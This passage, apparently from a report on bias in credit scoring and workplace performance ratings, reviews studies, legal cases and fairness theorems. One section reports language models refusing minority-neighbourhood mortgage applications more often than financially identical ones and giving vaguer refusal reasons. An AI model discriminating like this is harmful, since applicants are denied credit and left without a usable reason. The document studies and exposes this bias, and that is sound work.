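Blattner and Nelson tested whether better algorithms would narrow this gap. They trained several on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 facts from each credit record. Giving each group its own model did not noticeably narrow the gap, and neither did reweighting the data so that the groups counted equally. The same facts predicted default in much the same way in both groups, so a separate model had no distinct pattern to learn. An algorithm also cannot recover repayment history that is missing from the credit record.

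Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute that conclusion. They trained a machine-learning model on a national sample of Experian credit records and compared it with a widely used credit score between 2006 and 2016. The table gives both AUCs. "Minority" here means living in a ZIP code where most residents are black or Hispanic.

| Group | Credit score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
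| Minority | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Everyone else | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Lowest-income fifth | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Everyone else | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The model was more accurate than the credit score for every group and cut both gaps by more than half. It gave less weight to the length of the credit history, which helped people with short ones. It was also better at separating good risks from bad among people with low scores. In the "subprime" band, 44% of people defaulted overall, compared with 17% of those the model would have moved up to the next band.

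The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Blattner and Nelson's models predicted default about as well as the commercial score did, so the results do not rule out gains from a much more accurate model. Blattner and Nelson also studied only mortgage applicants, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy studied people with credit records in general. Their more accurate model still predicted less well for minority and low-income people than for others, and it could not score anyone without a credit record.

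About 32 million US adults have no credit score. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has corrected its widely cited 2015 estimate of how many people have no credit record, cutting it roughly in half. It also raised, by almost as much, its estimate of how many have records too thin or too old to score. The revised figures for December 2020 are 7.0 million adults with no record and 25.4 million with an unscored one, according to *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) uses nearly the same totals.

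Bank account data could help these people, because someone who has never borrowed may still have a regular income and a record of paying rent on time. FinRegLab, which researches financial data, tested this "cash-flow" information in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), using accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. It reports that a machine-learning model combining cash-flow and credit bureau data was the most accurate for every subgroup and had the highest approval rates for most of them at most levels of risk.

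Most of the improvement came from machine learning, and adding cash-flow data made a smaller difference. The study is good evidence that cash-flow data improves predictions for people who already have credit, but FinRegLab had too little data to judge the effect on people with little or no credit history, who have the most to gain.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

Lenders, like employers, have no outcomes for the applicants they turned away. Hurlin and colleagues call this problem "selective labels". The missing cases are not a random sample, because the lender chose whom to refuse.

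If a lender wrongly believes that people with only one credit account are bad risks and refuses all of them, its next model has no such borrowers to learn from, so nothing in the data contradicts the belief. If the lender instead makes exceptions for people with large savings, but savings are not among the model's inputs, the model learns from unusually safe borrowers and may underestimate the risk of others with one account. The lender is more likely to correct the second error, because it loses money on bad loans but never sees the profit it would have made from people it refused.

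A refusal can also keep the applicant's file thin. Without the loan, she has no repayments to add to her record, so her next score may be just as unreliable. Blattner and Nelson describe this as a way that past exclusion can persist after its original cause has gone. They did not measure how often it happens.

The researchers found two ways to estimate the missing outcomes. The first used applicants' other debts. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants had another loan or card on file, so the researchers could check whether rejected applicants later fell 90 days behind on a credit card or car loan. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, but the two were closely correlated among approved applicants.

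The second method used the Community Reinvestment Act, under which federal regulators periodically examine whether banks meet the credit needs of their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, and the extra loans go to people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. The default rate on the extra loans is therefore an estimate of the rate for such borrowers. Among people refinancing a mortgage, the estimates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

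These figures also provide a test for prejudice. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, minority borrowers who only just qualified should have defaulted less often than other borrowers who only just qualified. They did not, so the test showed no sign of prejudice in approvals. The large gap in approval rates is consistent with this result, because uneven information can produce such a gap without prejudice.

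A lender could collect the missing outcomes by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, much as the exploring model did for interviews in Li, Raymond and Bergman's hiring study. It would have to accept some losses on these loans. FinRegLab's cash-flow results also lack outcomes for refused applicants, because they come from accounts that lenders had agreed to open.

### What remains after a lender deletes race

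Removing race from a model's inputs removes only part of race's influence on the model. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods of equal size. North is 90% white and 10% black, and South is the reverse. In a lender's records, 10% of white borrowers and 20% of black borrowers defaulted, perhaps because black families had smaller savings to fall back on after losing a job. The lender removes race from the model's inputs but keeps the neighbourhood.

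The default rate is 11% in North and 19% in South. A model that uses only the neighbourhood predicts an average risk of 11.8% for white borrowers and 18.2% for black ones, which preserves 6.4 points of the ten-point difference between the races. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it approves everyone in North and nobody in South, which amounts to 90% of white applicants and 10% of black ones. It also refuses reliable black borrowers in South because of their neighbours' defaults.

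Some inputs that correlate with race also matter to repayment, so a lender cannot just drop them all. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a ZIP code or a college might predict default. It may affect a person's finances directly, as when a degree leads to a better-paid job. It may also indicate the person's race, which is associated with finances for other reasons, including past discrimination. An ordinary model combines both effects in one prediction. The two effects cannot be separated where racial groups barely overlap in the data, as at historically black colleges, which few white students attend.

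New kinds of data may help people with thin files while introducing new proxies for race. Lam cites research that linked default to buying cigarettes, browsing in incognito mode, and writing "please" or "promise" on an application. Bank and utility payments have a much clearer connection to whether someone can repay.

Ordinary credit records may carry less of this risk. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research which found that the usual scoring inputs do not act as proxies for race. Hurlin and colleagues tested several models on a database of retail borrowers after removing sex from the inputs, and most showed no detectable unfairness between men and women. Some of the most complex models still showed unfairness, and the technical settings chosen during training strongly affected the result. A lender therefore has to test its own model for proxies.

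A more flexible model may be better at reconstructing race from other inputs, which researchers call triangulation. It can also widen racial gaps without reconstructing race. For example, a simple model might add one penalty for a small deposit and another for irregular income. A flexible model could learn that having both is far riskier than the sum of the two penalties implies, and that having only one is less risky than its penalty implies. Applicants with both would then pay more, and those with only one would pay less. If black applicants are more likely to have both, they would be worse off on average even though the model has not inferred anyone's race.

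Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied both effects by comparing traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. According to Albanesi and Vamossy's summary, machine learning improved predictions for every group, but black and Hispanic borrowers became worse off relative to white and Asian ones. Fuster and colleagues attributed this to the machine-learning model's greater flexibility. Hurlin and colleagues add that machine learning widened the gap in interest rates.

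Albanesi and Vamossy's model moved people in minority ZIP codes up by about one percentile in the ranking, or roughly five points on a credit score. But among mortgage borrowers, whose race they could get from federal records, it moved black and Hispanic people down by about the same amount. They suggest this is because having a mortgage raises a conventional score more than it raises theirs. A more accurate model may therefore help minority borrowers in general while slightly hurting those who have mortgages, so a lender would need to check the effect on its own applicants.

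### The Earnest settlement

An investigation in Massachusetts shows how a lender's model, written rules and staff can all contribute to the same problem. On 10 July 2025, the state Attorney General's Office announced an agreement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and terms. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on them.

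Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, in which staff chose the inputs and decided how many points each was worth. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for the average loan default rate associated with a college. The state alleged that this input made black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected approvals and loan terms. It did not state the size of the gap.

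A college's default rate works like the neighbourhood in the example above. It may indicate something about the value of a degree, but using it also counts other people's defaults against each applicant who attended the same college. If black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the input disadvantages them as a group, whatever their own records.

Earnest also had rules that rejected people automatically. Until June 2023, it refused anyone without at least a green card (US permanent residence). It applied this rule before applicants had completed a full application, so it never assessed whether they could repay, and a better scoring model would not have helped them. The state alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

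Employees could also override the model. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 individual underwriters (the staff who decide on loans) changed decisions and prices at their own discretion. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to balance them, and they did not routinely record why they had made an exception. An underwriter could, for instance, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state said that some applicants in similar financial positions received different outcomes, and that employees had exchanged internal messages about underwriters' biases and misapplied adjustments.

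According to the state, Earnest designed its model for new student loans, a product it launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Amazon's recruiting models had similarly learned from past hiring. A model that copies human decisions applies the same pattern to everyone, so it can look consistent while repeating whatever was arbitrary in those decisions.

The state also alleged that Earnest sometimes gave refused applicants the wrong reasons. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, lacked options for school default rates and other education inputs, so they picked a different reason when the real one was missing. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how the scoring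 model had reached its result.

Earnest could have found some of these problems by testing for them. The state alleged that the company never tested its models for disparate impact or checked its underwriters' decisions for unequal treatment. Its policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

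Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, to stop using school default rates and school rankings, and to drop the green-card rule. It must also test its models and automatic rules every year, document its lending decisions, use methods that keep its models interpretable, and report to the state. The case rested on Massachusetts consumer protection law, though several claims relied on breaches of federal credit law as it stood before the 2026 change to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Because the case was settled, it sets no precedent. It is mainly useful as a detailed account of how the state thought the process had failed.

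### Language models as underwriters

A lender could also ask a general-purpose language model to assess an application. *Hidden in the Reasons* (November 2026) tested this on real mortgage applications from federal disclosure data. The researchers gave four models pairs of applications with identical finances. One application in each pair came from a mostly white census tract (a small area used for population statistics) and the other from a minority tract.

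Three of the four models refused the minority-tract version significantly more often, and the largest gap was 20.6 percentage points. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably narrow the gap, and under some conditions they widened it. Because the applicants' finances were the same, the models were responding to the neighbourhood information, which a name-swap test would have left unchanged.

All four models were small and open, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and included versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They are old by the standards of late 2026, so the gaps may not appear in current systems. Vohra and Ravikiran's tests of newer models found no significant gaps in lending, but they varied applicants' names rather than their neighbourhoods, so neither study settles how the newest models respond to neighbourhood.

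*Hidden in the Reasons* also asked the models to give a reason for each refusal, using the codes that lenders use in the federal data. The models' reasons matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, and often slightly worse for the minority-tract versions. Telling the models to avoid bias widened the gap between the two versions in how often the models answered "Other", a reason that leaves an applicant with nothing specific to correct or dispute.

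## Performance scores: biased ratings as the thing predicted

A lender can check whether a borrower defaulted, but an employer often has no comparable record of how well someone did a job, so it relies on the opinions of people who watched them work. A model trained on those opinions learns to predict what the raters think.

Performance and promotion systems use several kinds of data. Supervisors rate their staff, usually once a year. Customers leave scores after a call, a meal or a delivery. Software tracks activity, such as log-ins, sales or how closely a call handler follows a script. Employers also use written reviews, which a language model can now draft or score. Any of these can be an input to a model, and a rating is often also what the model is trained to predict.

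There is much less evidence on the performance-scoring systems employers use than on those used for hiring and credit. Researchers can send invented CVs to a company or study public mortgage data, but they cannot place an invented employee in a company, and employers rarely release their ratings. The best evidence comes from studies of human raters and a few legal cases.

### A model that makes no errors

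Suppose true performance follows the same normal distribution (a bell curve) in two groups of employees, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Supervisors rate group A accurately but rate everyone in group B 0.3 too low. The employer promotes anyone rated above 0.84, which is the top 20% of group A.

A member of group B needs a true performance of 1.14 to receive a rating of 0.84, and only 12.7% of the group perform that well. The impact ratio is 12.7/20, or about 0.63. With the same bias, a stricter cut-off produces a lower ratio:

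| Group A promoted | Group B promoted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 12.7% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 |

Now suppose the employer replaces the supervisors with a model that predicts their ratings perfectly. The model promotes the same people. If the employer checks the model against the ratings, it finds no false positives or false negatives in either group. Measured against true performance, the model misses 37% of the group B employees who deserve promotion and none of those in group A. The employer cannot calculate that figure, because it has only the ratings. It may even defend the impact ratio by pointing out that fewer people in group B have high ratings.

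The bias does leave one trace in how employees perform after promotion. Among those who only just win promotion, group B employees should do better, because their true performance is 1.14, compared with 0.84 in group A. Blattner and Nelson used the same reasoning to test for prejudice among mortgage lenders. But the employer needs a sound measure of later performance to see the difference. If the new supervisors also mark group B down by 0.3, both sets of employees will have ratings of 0.84 and the difference will not show.

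Real models predict ratings imperfectly, which can reduce the bias. A model can mark down group B only if its inputs help to identify the group or already contain the bias, as last year's ratings would. Without such inputs, its average prediction would be the same for both groups. However, it would match the ratings less closely than a model with good proxies for group membership, so an employer that chose the closest match would tend to choose the more biased model.

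### Supervisors' ratings of performance and potential

*"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain, using records from 2009 to 2015. Supervisors placed each employee on a "Nine Box" grid, a common tool with three levels for past performance and three for future potential. They could base the performance rating on evidence such as sales targets, but they had to forecast potential, with little formal guidance on what it meant.

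Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating, but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating and 13% less likely to be promoted. In newer figures from the *Supplemental Appendix* by Benson, Li and Shue (2025), 35% of men with the top performance rating and the highest potential rating were promoted each year, compared with 8% of men with the top performance rating and the lowest potential rating. About 16% of women's ratings combined top performance with the lowest potential, compared with 12% of men's.

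Overall, 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women won promotion each year. Differences in potential ratings accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that 1.6-point gap, while differences in performance ratings slightly favoured women. The impact ratio is 0.87, so the gap would not count as adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. But a modest gap can build up over a career. Women made up 56% of the chain's entry-level workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers, though other causes may have contributed to that decline.

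Later outcomes did not justify women's lower potential ratings. Among employees with the same ratings in one year, women had higher performance ratings in the next and were less likely to leave, yet supervisors continued to rate their potential lower. One reason may be that men were more likely to quit after missing a promotion, and supervisors gave higher potential ratings to people they feared losing, but this explains only 12% to 14% of the gap in potential ratings. *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) names stereotyping as the other mechanism.

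Most of this evidence compares one set of ratings with another, but the researchers also had sales records for 1,062 workers. Women sold more per hour than men, relative to centrally set goals, but received potential ratings 0.12 points lower on the three-point scale. Benson and colleagues also report that women who were narrowly promoted later outperformed men who were narrowly promoted. This finding is less certain because the appendix estimates the effect of promotion on later performance ratings separately for women and men, and both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

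The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (2026) examined 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesale company. Men received higher ratings for both performance and potential, but the differences were small to negligible, and the ratings predicted promotion about equally well for both sexes. An employer therefore has to examine its own ratings before training a model on them.

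Dropping a biased rating can make selection less accurate if the rating also contains useful information. Benson and colleagues simulated promotions that ignored both potential ratings and sex. The promotion gap between men and women almost disappeared, but the people selected performed worse on average in later years. A second simulation raised the potential ratings of top-performing women, which closed the gap and improved predicted performance. That adjustment treats employees differently by sex, which raises a disparate treatment problem, and supervisors could cancel it out by giving women lower ratings in advance.

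### Customer ratings

Customers can be biased too, and an employer has far less control over them than over its supervisors. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of a US restaurant chain by Masoud Kamalahmadi, Yong-Pin Zhou and a co-author. After paying on a tablet at the table, customers rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the restaurant. Managers used these ratings to judge the server, although the question was about the restaurant.

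The researchers analysed 259,281 responses from 25 restaurants over nine months of 2016. The chain assigned customers to servers in rotation, so each server had a similar mix of customers. After adjusting for factors such as experience, speed and workload, they found that women's ratings were 0.8% lower than men's, and minority servers' were 0.6% lower than white servers'. They inferred race and sex mainly from names, so they will have misclassified some servers.

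These differences are tiny, since 0.8% of a typical average of 8.75 is 0.07 points. But most servers' averages were so close together that a drop of 0.1 points would move a server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. If an employer gives the best shifts to its highest-ranked staff, a small bias can therefore noticeably reduce a server's income.

The researchers could not observe servers' accents, manner or appearance, so some of the gap might reflect differences in service. They looked for signs of customer bias by comparing regular customers with others and by taking servers' earlier ratings into account. They concluded that customers were biased, and that the racial bias came largely from uncertainty about the service. If so, giving customers more information about a server might reduce the racial bias. They thought this would help women less, because women's lower ratings seemed to reflect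 assumptions about status.

### Attendance and activity records

Activity records do not depend on anyone's opinion of a worker, but the employer still decides what to count. The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (order) of 31 December 2020 describes how the food delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders in Italy by attendance. Three trade unions had challenged the system in court.

Riders had a reliability score, which fell if they booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. They could log in only from inside the delivery zone. A second score rose when they made themselves available during peak hours on weekend evenings. Every Monday, the best-ranked 15% of riders could book sessions for the following week from 11 am, the next 25% from 3 pm, and everyone else from 5 pm. One rider testified that the first group could book as many as 40 hours, the second 13 to 17,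 and the third one or two.

The system took no account of why a rider had missed a session. A rider who was ill, on strike or caring for a sick child lost as much standing as one who stayed away for a trivial reason. The court held that treating these absences alike was indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. It was mainly concerned with riders who went on strike, since Italian courts treat union activity as a form of protected belief.

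Deliveroo argued that its system neither held nor collected riders' reasons for absence. But staff could restore a rider's scores in two cases: after an accident that prevented work on consecutive shifts, or after a technical failure. The court concluded that Deliveroo could have excused other absences and had chosen not to. It also held that Deliveroo had the burden of explaining exactly how it calculated the scores, which the company never did. The court awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had already stopped using the scores to control bookings, on 2 November 2020.

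Some accounts, including Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), call the ranking algorithm "Frank", but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate program that assigned orders. The ranking used set rules, but a model trained on the same records would have the same defect, because a rider's illness would appear in its data as unreliability. The court found that the system could put strikers at a disadvantage, which was enough under the law it applied. It did not measure how much work any group of riders had lost.

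An activity measure can also fail because the software misreads what a worker does. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) makes this allegation against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups behind the complaint, announced on 19 March 2025 that the groups had filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC. The complaint concerns D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons.

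According to the complaint, Intuit used software to transcribe D.K.'s calls and score how closely she followed a script. The software transcribed her speech incorrectly because of her deaf accent and marked her down for departing from the script when she had not. Her supervisors said they could not correct the measure, and Intuit moved her from telephone calls to text chat. Her other scores were high enough to earn her a bonus every year.

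In 2024, D.K. applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit required a recorded video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, the platform's subtitles were unavailable, and she had to rely on less accurate captions from her browser. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

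The complaint alleges that HireVue's software was likely to score D.K. unfairly. The platform can transcribe an applicant's speech, have one model interpret the transcript, and have another score the answers, so a transcription error can affect every later step. The complaint cites research in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It gives no score or transcript from D.K.'s interview, and infers from general research and the feedback that this happened to her. These are allegations, but an employer could check for the risk directly by comparing a sample of transcripts with the recordings for workers with different accents and disabilities.

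### Reviews written or scored by language models

Language models could introduce bias when they draft a review from a manager's notes or score the finished text. Direct tests of either use are hard to find, so the evidence comes mostly from related tasks.

Academic peer review is one of the closest comparisons to workplace performance reviews, because it involves judging a piece of work. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers in which language models could tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but still rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a leading male economist or an elite institution than when it was anonymous. A similar experiment on machine-learning papers found a strong preference for prestigious institutions across nine models, with smaller and less consistent effects of the author's sex. If workplace reviews follow the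 same pattern, a model given an employee's job title or past ratings might score the same work differently.

Other evidence suggests a preference for women. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed with statements about the workplace in 12 languages. They also reversed each statement to check for consistency. All ten models favoured female managers over male ones. But agreeing with a general statement is a different task from scoring an individual's work, and models can favour women in one task and men in another, as in the CV tests on hiring and pay.

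A model can also pass on bias from the text it receives. Exley and Kessler's *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion* reports experiments with more than 4,000 online workers and 10,000 young people, in which women described their performance less favourably than men who had performed equally well, even when they had nothing to gain from promoting themselves. Many employers ask staff to assess themselves before a review. A model that accurately summarised those assessments would give women weaker reviews than men for the same work.

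An employer could adapt the name-swap test by giving the model the same notes under different names and comparing the drafts and scores, though this would miss any bias already in the notes.

### Whether standard scoring reduces managers' bias

Defenders of these systems can reply that managers are already biased, and that a standard formula at least applies the same rules to everyone. They are partly right, because a formula can remove differences between harsh and lenient managers and give more weight to records such as sales. At the retail chain, women did better on sales than their potential ratings implied, so a formula based on sales might have helped them.

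At the same chain, nearly 80% of the gender gap in potential ratings would have remained even if every manager had been equally strict. Women's ratings were 0.083 points lower than men's overall, and 0.066 points lower when Benson and colleagues compared only people who had the same manager.

Training a model on many managers' ratings does not necessarily remove the remaining bias. Suppose one manager in three underrates group B by 0.9 and the other two are fair, so the average bias is 0.3. A model that can identify group B from its inputs will tend to mark down everyone in the group by 0.3, including those whose own managers were fair. Averaging cancels bias only when some managers favour one group and some favour the other.

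Research on credit is also mixed. Hurlin and colleagues cite the study that found no racial discrimination in credit card limits, but also one that found racial gaps in interest rates about as large at online "fintech" lenders as at traditional ones. Neither result is strong evidence about performance scores, where the target is usually less reliable than a record of repayment.

To find out whether a scoring system reduces bias, an employer would need a measure of performance that comes from neither the managers nor the system. For some jobs, this could be sales, adjusted for shift and location. For others, it could be a sample of work that assessors judge without knowing whose it is. The employer could then have managers and the system score the same employees, and compare the gaps in scores between groups when measured performance is equal.

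The strongest test would be for the employer to introduce the system in randomly chosen branches first and compare each group's promotions, pay and later performance there with those in branches where managers still decide alone. The employer would have to keep recording managers' independent ratings in both sets of branches, because managers who see the system's score may adjust their own to match.

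## Why the main fairness criteria cannot all be met

Even with reliable records of outcomes, an employer or lender has to choose which comparison to make between groups. The same system can pass one of the usual comparisons and fail another, and in most circumstances no system can pass all of them.

This problem became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool many US courts use to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both descriptions were accurate.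 She also showed that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both standards when groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in these records, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

### Four criteria in one lending example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and, unrealistically, someone knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
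|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Repayers approved | 720 | 540 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 | 60 |
| Total approved | 800 | 600 |

Here a false positive is an approved applicant who would default, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would repay. G is the applicant's group and S is her score. Y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would default. D is 1 if the lender approves her and 0 if it refuses. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant in group A.

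- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equal error rates requires both the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), and the false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G), to be the same in the two groups.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision, the share of approved applicants who would repay: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) must be the same in both groups.
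- Calibration requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) = s in both groups, for every score s. Of the people who score 0.7, 70% should repay, whichever group they belong to.

Under demographic parity, a benefit such as credit should reach each group in proportion to the number who apply. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that many people reject this criterion because it ignores who would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B. The impact ratio would be 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule even though every decision would be correct. The imperfect lender in the table has the same ratio.

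The equal error rates criterion instead requires that people who would behave in the same way have the same chance of approval. The lender meets half of this requirement, because it refuses 10% of the repayers in each group. But it approves 40% of group A's defaulters and only 15% of group B's.

Predictive parity and calibration both express the idea that a decision or score should be equally good evidence about anyone who receives it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason to care about this. If the same score meant an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in the other, a lender would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group.

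The lender satisfies predictive parity, since 90% of the approved applicants in each group would repay. But predictive parity covers only approved applicants. Of those the lender refused, 40% in group A would have repaid (80 of 200), compared with 15% in group B (60 of 400). A calibrated score can also fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off, as Chouldechova points out, because one group's approved applicants may mostly score just above the cut-off while the other's score far above it.

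### Why equal precision produces unequal error rates

The gap between 40% and 15% follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share who would repay. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the precision, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. For a group of N applicants:

1. The group contains pN repayers, and the lender approves (1 − FNR) × pN of them.
2. These people make up a share PPV of everyone approved, so the number of approved defaulters is (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
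3. The group contains (1 − p)N defaulters. Dividing the approved defaulters by this number gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

The result is Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first term, the number of repayers for every defaulter, is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The other two terms are 1/9 and 0.9 in both groups. The false positive rate is therefore 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 40% in group A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 15% in group B. No algorithm can remove this difference unless it changes the precision or the false negative rate in one of the groups, or makes no mistakes.

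Suppose the lender tries to equalise the error rates by approving only 30 of group A's defaulters instead of 80. The false positive rate is now 15% in both groups, and the impact ratio rises to 600/750, or 0.80. But precision is now 96% in group A and 90% in group B. An approved applicant from group B is now a worse risk than one from group A, so a lender interested only in profit has a reason to prefer group A. To refuse 50 more defaulters without losing any repayers, the lender also needs better information about group A, because raising the cut-off alone would exclude some repayers too.

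The lender could instead keep precision at 90% in both groups and lower group A's false positive rate to 15%. The identity means that group A's false negative rate would then be much higher. The lender could approve only 270 of group A's 800 repayers, along with 30 defaulters.

If the lender meets demographic parity by approving 700 people in each group, its precision in group B cannot exceed 600/700, or 85.7%, because the group has only 600 repayers. Even with perfect foresight, the lender would have to refuse 100 repayers in group A and approve 100 defaulters in group B.

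Could it have demographic parity and equal error rates together? A group's selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, the difference between their selection rates is

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

The base rates differ by 0.20, so the selection rates can be equal only if the second bracket is zero. That happens when repayers and defaulters are equally likely to be approved, which makes the decision a lottery. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion graphically. A lottery that approved 70% of all applicants would treat the groups identically by both standards, but 20% of approved applicants in group A and 40% in group B would default.

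Some pairs of criteria are compatible. The lender could satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity by approving 540 repayers and 60 defaulters in each group. It would then refuse 260 of group A's repayers but only 60 of group B's. *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examines which of six common measures can be satisfied together. It identifies 12 combinations to which no other measure can be added. Seven contain two measures and five contain three.

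### The same conflict in scores

The identity applies to decisions to approve or refuse. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before a cut-off turns them into decisions. Instead of equal error rates, they required both groups to have the same average score among repayers and the same average score among defaulters. They then asked when a calibrated score could meet both conditions.

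Calibration fixes the total of each group's scores. If 100 people score 0.7, their scores add up to 70, and 70 of them repay. Added over all scores, group A's total must be 800 and group B's must be 600. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters, both the same in the two groups. Then:

Group A: 800y + 200x = 800

Group B: 600y + 400x = 600

The first equation gives x = 4(1 − y) and the second gives x = 1.5(1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If repayers average 0.9 in both groups, calibration requires group A's defaulters to average 0.40 and group B's to average 0.15.

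The theorem has two exceptions. One is perfect prediction, as in the solution above, and the other is equal base rates, which make the two equations identical and so allow many solutions. One of these solutions gives everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but is useless to a lender, though more informative solutions may exist. Otherwise, the theorem holds however the lender produces its scores, even if a loan officer replaces the model.

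### How close a lender can get

Organisations seldom need groups to match exactly. A lender might accept differences of up to five percentage points in precision and in each error rate. In the example, it could meet that standard by approving 40 of group A's defaulters. The false positive rates would then be 20% for group A and 15% for group B, precision would be 94.7% and 90% respectively, and both false negative rates would be 10%.

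In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested how often such a compromise exists, using five real datasets on school exams, loans, diabetes, and employment and other census topics. They took 16 outcomes from these datasets and compared groups by traits such as sex, race or parents' education, which made 32 combinations of outcome and trait. For each combination, they searched for a list of people to select that kept precision and both error rates nearly equal across groups. The lists contained 30% false positives, to imitate an imperfect model. (Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, mistakenly give the number of datasets as 18.)

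At least one suitable list was found in 29 of the 32 combinations. The size of the base-rate gap mattered, as did how close the rates were to 50%. In Taiwanese loan data, 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, and a suitable list existed at every length tested. In a diabetes dataset, the rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, and only lists covering 5% to 10% of the people were suitable. One of the failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils. A slightly larger gap between racial groups in US commuting data caused less trouble because the rates were closer to 50%.

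This is good evidence that a fair selection usually exists, but weaker evidence that a lender could make one. Bell and colleagues searched using the true outcomes, whereas a lender has to choose before it knows who will repay. They left open how to train a model that finds such a selection. They also did not require equal selection rates, and the compromise that approves 40 of group A's defaulters still has an impact ratio of 0.79. Comparing smaller groups, such as black women with white men, tends to widen the base-rate gaps and leaves fewer solutions.

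Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a score can come arbitrarily close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The two findings are compatible because a tolerance of five points is large when the base rates differ by ten, and the set of solutions shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. Before it sees the results, the lender should decide how large a gap it will accept in each measure. Dai and Xiao argue for keeping several conflicting measures and setting a tolerance for each, because dropping a measure also drops the moral view behind it.

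### What theorists added in 2026

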